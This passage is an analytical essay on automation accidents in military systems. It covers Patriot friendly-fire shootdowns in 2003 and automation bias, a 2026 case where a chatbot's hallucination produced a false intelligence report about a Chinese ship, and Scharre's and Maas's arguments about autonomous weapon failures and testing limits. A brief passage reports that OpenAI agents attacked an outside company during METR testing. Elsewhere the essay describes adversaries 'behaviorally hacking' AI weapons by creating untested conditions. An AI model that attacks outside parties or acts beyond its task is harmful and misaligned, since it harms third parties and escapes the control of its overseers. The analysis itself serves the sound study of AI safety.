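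The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and knew little about the other aircraft in the area.

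The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had followed the rules, and the US military's own investigation concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

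According to Scharre, this battery was in semi-automatic mode and three safeguards failed at once: the computer's classification, the IFF and the operator. The safeguards depended on one another, though Scharre calls them independent. The computer treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and the British inquiry found that a reply would have prevented the classification. The operator then relied on the computer and the IFF. One faulty power supply had probably weakened all three safeguards, so the accident was closer to a common-cause failure than to a coincidence.

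### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly aircraft regularly.

On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

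That day the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The likely cause was interference between Patriot radars, which could create false tracks when the radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries from battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and picked up the F/A-18 instead. Scharre mentions this possibility but treats the hit on the F/A-18 as unexplained.

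The standby rule was the kind of precaution Perrow had warned about, because it gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have cancelled the shot after the launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to intercept.

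### Two in 11 and three in 12

Scharre counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The figures are consistent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Adding the Tornado and the F/A-18 gives Scharre's total of 11, and adding the F-16 gives Ding's 12. Scharre's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because Patriot didn't fire in the F-16 incident.

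Both percentages are based on very few cases. With two mistakes in 11 shots, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The total also combines two kinds of target. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles that Patriot fired at were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile it fired at was the Tornado.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) emphasised that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Neither found that a ballistic missile had harmed coalition forces.

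Mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one per 20,500. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown. If there were 2 million observations, for example, the rate would be one shootdown per million.

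The error rate per flight matters to a pilot, but an operator about to fire needs to know how often a warning is real. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, even a small error rate could make many warnings false. If the computer had misclassified 1 friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false warnings over the whole war, along with nine real ones. An operator would have been right to doubt any single warning, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

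Scharre uses the Defense Science Board's point to show how unlikely accidents become "normal". But the point only restates the cumulative-risk formula, which doesn't account for complexity. The board thought the risk could be reduced by fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

### Hawley on automation bias

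In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory studied the question and found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Scharre quotes the Army researchers as calling it "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

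Hawley traces this trust largely to the Army, which after 1991 gave Patriot crews less training and let their level of experience fall. The training was mostly rote drills to qualify soldiers for crew duty, so they had little practice with ambiguous cases. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision without taking over completely.

Hawley thinks better training would only partly solve the problem. People are poor at watching a screen for hours while nothing unusual happens. When they no longer do a task themselves, they also become slower to notice trouble and to take control. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He writes that the requirement for "positive human control" of such weapons has often meant little more than having somebody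 sit at the console.

Hawley had made many of these points in an unpublished paper in 1992. An Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This makes his explanation more convincing than one written after the event. But he admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often.

Automation bias fits the Tornado case best, although the crew had few ways to check the computer. They had already tried the IFF and had no direct link to headquarters. They could have waited, but if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. Given their instructions, it was fairly reasonable for them to trust the computer, and the Army deserves more of the blame than they do. In the F/A-18 case, the officer erred mainly by misunderstanding which mode the system was in.

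The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake. Aegis had the correct altitude, and the airliner would probably have survived if the crew had believed it. Teaching operators to distrust computers would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others. Operators need to know which outputs are reliable, and they need time and a second source of information to check the rest.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites automation bias in arguing that Congress should require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The Tornado case shows that such a law would not be enough by itself, because the Patriot crew approved the shot.

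### Three explanations for the shootdowns

Scharre calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. High-reliability theorists would point to how poorly the Army had prepared its crews. Ding thinks both explanations start too late, because they mostly cover what happened after the military received the equipment. He argues that software causes accidents when its users have little say while contractors are writing it.

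The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method. The contractor agrees on a full list of requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Soldiers and sailors try it near the end, when changes are expensive, so known defects remain. For Aegis, RCA sent the Navy a written specification, and Jaffe recalls that the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army had already paid for it and used it anyway.

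Ding's clearest example comes from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot had failed to intercept it because of a small timekeeping error in its software, which grew the longer the system ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running for so long.

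Each explanation accounts for some of the facts:

| Shootdown | Normal accident | Poorly prepared crew | Users had little say in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Aegis may have given the airliner's number to another aircraft | Crew had little experience of using Aegis under pressure | No indicator of climb or descent |
| Tornado, 2003 | Several faults combined within about a minute | Crew had learned to trust the system | Criteria for a missile were too broad |
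| F/A-18, 2003 | A false track combined with a new standby rule | Officer misunderstood the automatic mode | Automatic mode gave operators little control |

For the Vincennes, Ding's explanation is the strongest. Jaffe, who had experience as a user, asked for the missing indicator more than a decade before the shootdown. Congress's auditors also provided evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight, because they had finished the interviews for their report on weapons testing by March 1988, although they published it three weeks after the shootdown. They found that crews in the Aegis trials could guess roughly when a test attack would come and from which direction. The Navy's 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

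Poor preparation still played a part. *Newsweek* reported that one of the Vincennes's tactical officers was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding replies that even a well-trained crew could have struggled with these displays in combat. That seems right, but better training might still have helped.

The Tornado case is more evenly balanced. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or told crews about it in training. Because people had foreseen the danger, the shootdown was not a system accident by Perrow's definition.

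Ding also relies on the Defense Science Board's finding that the IFF had performed badly in many exercises and that nobody had fixed it. This is weaker evidence about the Tornado, because the British inquiry found that the battery's equipment for encrypted IFF queries was working and blamed a power supply fault in the aircraft. Giving Patriot's users more say in its software would not have fixed that fault, but it might have led to narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, which would have protected the Tornado even without a working IFF.

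Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much in the time available. But the British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which suggests that a better-prepared crew might have avoided the shootdown. The crew would have needed to know that the computer made this kind of mistake, and to have rules that allowed for such mistakes.

Ding concedes that the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory best. The false track came from an interaction between radars, which would have been hard to discover during development. The standby rule strengthens the case for Perrow's theory, because commanders had introduced it less than two weeks earlier and no developer could have tested it. Better training might have reminded the officer which mode the batteries were in, but he would still have seen a false missile track.

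Hawley accepts all three explanations. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, denies that Patriot units were high-reliability organisations, and blames the waterfall method for leaving faults in place. Ding argues that poor development can make a system complex or prevent its operators from running it safely, and he doesn't claim that his theory replaces the other two.

The main weakness of Ding's argument is how he chose his cases. He looked at accidents, including the McCain collision, and traced each one to the waterfall method. But if the Pentagon developed most of its software this way, most accidents would involve waterfall software whether or not the method caused them. He needs to show that software developed differently leads to fewer accidents.

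### The Kabul airlift

Ding describes one case in which the US military developed software differently. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run had built the tool in short cycles, in which users tried each version and asked for changes. Its work had replaced a project begun in 2006 whose developers still had little contact with users a decade later.

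The evacuation's 2,627 flights were far more than the tool could comfortably handle, and it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours Kessel Run's engineers had made several repairs, testing them on a separate copy of the software while liaison officers passed on what the users needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led the unit at the time, said this would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

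The case shows that close contact with users can help engineers repair software quickly, but it is weaker evidence about preventing accidents. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and a failure would have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch. For example, an aircraft might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. The planning tool was also much more loosely coupled than Patriot. Its engineers had hours to find a fault while the operation continued, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

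Ding also warns that continuous changes may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control, where a faulty update could be disastrous. The US military is moving Aegis and other major combat systems towards continuous development, so researchers may eventually be able to compare accident rates under the two methods.

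## A false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

Patriot and Aegis classified aircraft by rules that engineers had written years earlier. By 2026 American analysts were also using chatbots, which compose answers from patterns learned from huge amounts of text, and whose false statements can read as fluently as true ones. That spring, during the war with Iran, a chatbot helped to produce a false intelligence report, which warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

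### From the manifest to the boarding party

The report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

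Officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

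### What rests on unnamed sources

Other outlets mostly retold CNN's story, so their agreement adds little confirmation. CNN's sources are anonymous, and different parts of the story depend on different numbers of them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One source |
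| It "almost started a war" | One source |
| Chatbots had made things up elsewhere in the intelligence community | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |
| What checks the report went through before it reached the forces | Unknown |

Most outlets attribute the two quotations to the same person, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people. It also says the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of secret and public material, whereas the other accounts say the chatbot combined them. The difference matters because an analyst who supplied everything would have known what the chatbot had to work with. If the chatbot searched government files by itself, the analyst may not have known which documents it relied on, and the mistake would have been harder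 to spot.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's request for comment. Engadget said in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* that it had also asked the Pentagon and was waiting for a reply.

Four sources make the outline fairly credible, although they may all have heard it from the same colleagues. The details deserve less trust, as the doubtful newspaper story about the wrong tape at NORAD in 1979 shows. Retellings have already exaggerated the 2026 story. CNN reported components of a weapons programme, but TechRadar wrote "nuclear arms on board" in the headline of *'It almost started a war'*.

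### The Pentagon's push for AI

The analyst used AI for research and formatting, which is roughly what the Pentagon wanted. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, it was supposed to let them "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse images. It is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil.

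In January 2026 Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", which he said would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo on the strategy promised the leading American models to all three million of the department's civilian and military staff, "at all classification levels". According to Engadget, the department reportedly made a deal in February for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and it formed a partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Engadget also reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company.

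TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people, about 43 percent of the department's staff, had used GenAI.mil and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is an average of between one prompt every ten days and three a week per person, so most of them were probably still learning what the tools get wrong.

Even so, the total is large enough for rare mistakes to add up. If staff entered 30 million prompts, 1 answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, and people caught 99.9 percent of those errors, 30 would still get through. A tool used this widely therefore needs a much lower error rate, or much better checking, than one used by a few specialists.

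Officials want AI because it could speed up decisions in battle and because they don't want to fall behind China. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made a similar case for his own agency. Ratcliffe said that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" because none exists. He is right that every approach has risks, and analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots. But an agency can adopt AI quickly and still require someone to check a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo against the manifest.

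The military had no common rule of this kind. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. Using different models can help because they are less likely to make the same mistake, which is why Dietterich recommended combining several. But a former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the tools may share many weaknesses while the checks on them vary from office to office.

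### One error, passed along

On the known facts, the incident looks like a component failure accident that people stopped in time. The chatbot made one error, and the effects followed in a predictable order. The false finding went into a report, which set off preparations for a boarding. The error was also easy to foresee. Chatbots are well known to invent facts, a problem called hallucination, and one of CNN's sources said this had already caused trouble elsewhere in the intelligence community.

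The chatbot's error had an effect only because the analyst accepted it, the second use of AI made it look official, and a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions made it plausible. A defender of Perrow could argue that this combination made it a normal accident, but almost any mistake that spreads through an organisation depends on several conditions like these. At Three Mile Island, the leak and the misleading gauge interacted outside the planned sequence, whereas the false report reached the forces by the route that intelligence reports normally take.

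The combination of sources is the best reason to hesitate. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, who warns that AI can draw conclusions that appear in no single document. He imagines a system that uses maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to work out which military units will soon be in trouble. Lee was worried about secrets, but false conclusions can arise in the same way. Perhaps the manifest and an intercepted message were both accurate, but the chatbot wrongly linked them to the same cargo. Someone who checked each document separately would have found nothing wrong. That would be closer to Perrow's idea of an interaction. However, people have always made this kind of mistake too, and a checker who asked which document mentioned nuclear parts would have discovered that none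 did.

An explanation based on management fits better. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that, according to several sources, younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. If supervisors knew about earlier hallucinations and carried on as before, the pattern would also resemble NASA's acceptance of foam loss, but one anonymous remark is too little to establish that they did.

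### How the format hid the chatbot

A commander cannot inspect a ship's manifest or listen to the intercepts. In *AI and expertise*, an article published by the CIA, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. The people who planned the boarding had to rely on the report, so they had to judge how far to trust it partly by how it looked.

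Before chatbots, a properly formatted report was some evidence of careful work, because someone had to read the material and write it up. Reports could be wrong, but a completely unsupported one took effort to produce. AI removes most of that effort and formats a mistaken finding as neatly as a sound one. The relief-valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, since it showed whether the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it was closed.

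Combining secret and public sources may also have made the report more convincing. Readers told that a finding draws on both intercepts and public records will tend to assume that each supports it, but if the chatbot made the identification, perhaps neither supported it.

The analyst may well have shown automation bias, like the Patriot crews. But the officials who received the report apparently didn't know that AI had been involved, so training them to be sceptical of AI would have made little difference unless someone had also told them it had been used.

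The claim itself gave little reason for doubt, because American officers might have expected to find a ship carrying nuclear parts during a war with Iran, much as the Vincennes's crew had expected an attack. Petrov, by contrast, distrusted his alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

It would be more useful for a report to state which claims came from a chatbot, and which document supports each one, than to carry a label saying that AI had helped. An analyst who tried to name a supporting document for the nuclear claims would probably have found the mistake. A label might also have prompted an earlier check, but if hundreds of thousands of people use these tools, it will soon be on a large share of all reports and readers will stop noticing it.

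This takes time, and saving time is a large part of AI's appeal. MeriTalk describes a tool, built for the White House's World Cup task force, that cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Suppose checking a report's sources takes another 20 minutes, with or without AI. In an eight-hour day, a person who uses the tool and checks every report could finish 22, up from 12 with the old method, while one who skips the checks could finish 320. A manager who counts reports will be tempted to let staff skip the checks.

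### Time to check

The boarding was much less tightly coupled than the Patriot shootdowns. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and a navy can follow it. Unless the ship was about to reach port, the Americans could probably have waited a few hours while someone reread the intelligence. Nobody has published the ship's position or how long the preparations took, so the amount of slack is uncertain.

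It is also unclear why officials looked at the report again. If the military always reviews the underlying intelligence before a boarding, a safeguard worked, though late. If one person happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through. It was similarly hard to tell whether safeguards or luck had prevented disaster in the near misses Sagan studied.

The claim that this "almost started a war" is harder to accept than the rest of the story, because war would have required a boarding to go badly and China to respond with force. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. China was angry, but there was no fighting. That error involved no chatbot, so false intelligence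 about a Chinese cargo is not new.

The Yinhe affair is only partly reassuring about 2026. In 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate, and the United States was not at war with Iran. In an armed boarding, people on either ship could start shooting before the two governments can talk.

### The school in Minab

During the same war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part. Hegseth had said that the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran, so AI probably contributed to some strikes, but his statement does not show whether it contributed to this one.

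The publicly known facts fit several different explanations. People might have chosen the target from an old map without using AI. Software might have proposed the building and an officer approved it without looking closely. A weapon aimed at something else might have missed. Or two accurate records might have combined to produce a false target, which nobody had thought possible. Only the last would be a system accident in Perrow's sense. Each would call for a different remedy, and a new rule about AI would not prevent errors caused by old maps or weapons that miss.

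Even an official statement that AI had been used would not settle the question, because it matters what the AI did. The analyst in the Chinese ship case used AI twice, and the first use produced the false finding.

People can argue in detail about the Vincennes and the Tornado because the American and British authorities published long investigations. The only public source on the Chinese ship is one news article, and for Minab the public does not even know what part, if any, AI played. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep such cases secret, to protect their methods and avoid blame, so the known cases are mostly those that somebody leaked or that were too visible to hide. Airlines publish both their accidents and their flights, but nobody outside the armed forces can say how many other cases there are or how often military AI is used without trouble.

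## What changes when AI takes over military decisions

Few cases are public, so people who argue about AI in war have to reason largely from accidents with other technologies. Paul Scharre did this in 2016 to examine how much harm could result from the failure of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human approval. He left law and ethics aside and assumed the weapon would work properly most of the time.

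### Scharre's argument

Scharre spreads his argument over some fifty pages. In outline it has five premises:

1. Modern weapons are complex. They operate in surroundings that their designers can't fully anticipate, against enemies who try to make them fail.
2. Better design, testing and training make failures rarer, but over a long enough period of use some will happen.
3. The harm from a failure depends on how much the weapon can do before a person corrects it.
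4. If a weapon waits for approval before each attack, a person can stop it after the first mistake. An autonomous weapon can go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.
5. Weapons that run the same software share its faults, so many of them could fail in the same way at once.

He concludes that an autonomous weapon can fail far more destructively than an equivalent weapon that waits for approval, even if it fails less often. Armed forces should therefore accept the risk only when the military need is very great.

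He supports the first two premises partly with figures on software errors. Programmers typically leave 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of these rates it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most software errors do no harm, but some cause trouble only in unusual situations. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on eight aircraft shut down as the planes crossed the International Date Line. The line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave when the planes crossed it. NASA did eliminate the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that took teams of engineers, and the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines.

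The argument depends less on normal accident theory than Scharre suggests. The last three premises would still be true if every failure came from an ordinary bug or a careless supervisor, and the second requires only that the failure rate be above zero. Hopkins could reject Perrow's explanation of every accident in the report and still accept the argument's conclusion. Perrow's theory matters mainly to whether engineers could make these failures rare enough not to worry about.

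### Damage potential and four ways to attack a radar

Scharre calls the harm in the third premise damage potential. It depends on the weapon's task, surroundings, speed, range and ammunition supply, and on how long a person needs to notice a failure and intervene. A person at the wheel of a self-driving car greatly lowers its damage potential at low speed, but a driver who isn't paying attention barely lowers it at motorway speed in dense traffic.

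He compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist today. The American HARM is a missile, and the Harpy is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a radar and then crashes into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. All four could use the same sensor and the same program for recognising a radar. Suppose the program starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

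| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that waits for approval | A person approves each target | Hours | One |
| Autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

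The HARM could hit a wrong target only within the few minutes it can search, and somebody has to aim it at a known or likely radar. A Harpy can search for more than 30 times as long, and its operators may be unable to call it back, but it can attack only once. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire searches as widely as an autonomous one, but a person who sees its first missile hit the wrong target can refuse to approve a second.

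The drones also change what a commander decides at launch. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it can't return. But a commander could send a reusable drone to patrol during a crisis, before anyone had decided to fight. If the drone autonomously found and destroyed an enemy radar, it might start a war even though it had worked as designed.

Human approval does less to prevent the first mistake, because the operator often sees only what the weapon's own sensors report. The Patriot crew in 2003 approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado. Scharre accepts this limit and values the operator mainly for being able to stop a failure from repeating.

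### What is different about AI

Much of this applies to any automatic weapon, including one that follows simple rules. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) gives reasons to expect AI in particular to be prone to system accidents.

The first is opacity. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns from examples, and even its designers often can't explain how it reached an answer. When it fails, its operators may not know whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or enemy interference. Many AI systems also act too fast for a supervisor to interrupt. Maas adds, as Perrow did about reactors, that safety devices such as monitoring software and automatic cut-offs can make matters worse. Finally, the people who build and run AI face deadlines and competition, which discourage them from reporting small faults or sharing what they have learned. War adds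 unreliable data, greater speed and an enemy who sends false signals.

Maas and Scharre cite a 2015 experiment on networks trained to recognise objects in pictures. The networks classified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Such a network might well make fewer mistakes than a person, but its operators would have trouble guessing where it would go wrong, because no person would make those mistakes.

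Maas also worries that there will be few warnings before an AI accident, because nobody knows what a near miss looks like inside a neural network. This seems too pessimistic for systems whose results people can check. For example, officials caught the false report on the Chinese ship without knowing how the chatbot worked. The worry is more convincing for errors that leave no trace, such as a wrong classification that happens to have no effect.

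Maas expects less trouble in two situations. In one, people in an organisation have to act on the AI's output and have time to check it, as when a court receives a computer's advice on a sentence. In the other, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and can gain from sharing lessons. These exceptions are more useful than his general claim that AI accidents are inevitable, because they help identify where the danger is. The Chinese ship case met the first condition, but a fast exchange of fire between two armed forces would meet neither. Maas also suggests that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, but he offers no accident rates to support the comparison.

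*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) adds two properties, availability and incompleteness, to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Few organisations can build a reactor, but many people can download and run a language model, so accidents can begin in many more places, under both good and bad managers. Models are also incomplete. People expect a reactor to work whenever conditions are normal, but researchers often accept a model once it scores well enough on a test, even though it may do badly on unfamiliar data.

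Their evidence for complexity is mixed. They point out that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but size alone doesn't make a model dangerous. Their example of machine translation is better. Older translation programs worked in stages, and programmers could check the result of each one. A modern network translates in a single step, so programmers can't check it in the same way. One such system translated "good morning" as "attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble.

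Parts of their paper are now out of date. Bianchi and colleagues assumed that AI systems were highly specialised and couldn't do tasks they weren't designed for. They wrote that few systems linked several models together, and they expected no fatal risks any time soon. Since then, developers have built general-purpose models that write, program and analyse documents, and have turned them into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and can work in groups. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while being tested, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The expectation about fatal risks was doubtful even in 2023, since the paper itself mentions an applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations.

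These changes strengthen the paper's main argument. Bianchi and colleagues thought that the AI of the time was complex but not yet tightly coupled, and that the danger would come when people connected models to one another and to important equipment, which they have now begun to do. Maas's paper is less dated, because he was already writing about narrow AI systems in large networks, and a general-purpose model is at least as hard to understand as a narrow one.

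### Fifty operators and fifty copies

Suppose 50 operators each make the same kind of decision, and each independently gets it wrong 1 time in 100. Then replace them with 50 copies of one program. The program has a fault that an unusual condition triggers 1 time in 100, and when it does, every copy gets the decision wrong. Both groups average 0.5 errors per 50 decisions, but the operators will usually make one error or none, while the copies will make either none or 50.

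| | 50 independent operators | 50 copies with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no errors | 61 percent | 99 percent |
| Chance of at least five errors | About 1 in 7,000 | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 50 are wrong | Practically zero | 1 percent |

Scharre says that human variety protects an army against mass failure. Thousands of soldiers will make mistakes, but they are very unlikely to all make the same one at the same moment. He therefore wants armed forces to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type in use at once could do together.

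An army that can survive a few scattered errors but not fifty together should prefer the operators. But if a single mistaken attack would start a war, the copies are much safer, because the table puts their chance of at least one error at 1 percent, compared with 39 percent for the operators. Scharre mentions that a mistake could escalate a crisis, but he doesn't consider that identical machines might make such a mistake less often.

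Real people and programs are less extreme than those in the example. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same computer, so their errors were not independent. Copies of a program usually face different situations, so a fault may affect only the few that meet the condition that triggers it. An enemy who discovers that condition can try to create it for every copy. Maas recommends a variety of AI designs for this reason. Variety will help less if the designs are built on the same underlying model or trained on the same data.

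### What testing can show

Testing a program is a good way to find common hidden faults but a poor way to find rare ones. As with reactor-years, if a program passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A program that fails once in 1,000 trials on average still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000.

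Even a low failure rate can produce many accidents when a weapon makes a great many decisions. Scharre imagines officials who might reasonably think a weapon safe because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces each time it encounters them. But over 2 million such encounters in a campaign, as many as Patriot may have had in 2003, it would fire on them about 200 times. To show that the rate was below 1 in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

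No armed force can stage 3 million live trials, but a computer can simulate them. Those trials are good evidence only if the simulation resembles the war. Programmers who forget about the International Date Line when they write an aircraft's software may forget about it again when they write the simulator, and the simulated trials would then miss the error.

A weapon can pass every test and still fail in war if it meets conditions the tests did not cover. Suppose the tests cover 99 percent of the situations the weapon will meet, and it never fails in those but fails half the time in the other 1 percent. Testers could run a billion trials without finding a problem, yet the weapon would fail in 1 out of 200 encounters.

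An enemy makes this worse because he can look for untested situations and create them. If he creates them in 1 encounter out of 5, the same weapon will fail in 1 out of 10. He can make it fail without breaking into its computer, by learning how it reacts and exploiting that, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking".

Developers also keep changing the software. Downer attributed the safety of airliners partly to designs that stayed much the same for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months. A military that installs a new version, even to correct a fault, can't assume that the results of earlier trials still apply.

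The same arithmetic limits what anyone can know about people, since no army has watched an officer make 3 million decisions to fire. But commanders can draw on centuries of experience of how people fail, and a person can notice that an instruction makes no sense. Scharre gives the example of a radio order to attack friendly forces, which a soldier would probably take for an enemy trick but a machine might carry out.

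### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

A program can pass every test on its own and still cause trouble when it interacts with other programs. Scharre gives the example of the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes.

The trouble started in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two American regulators. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

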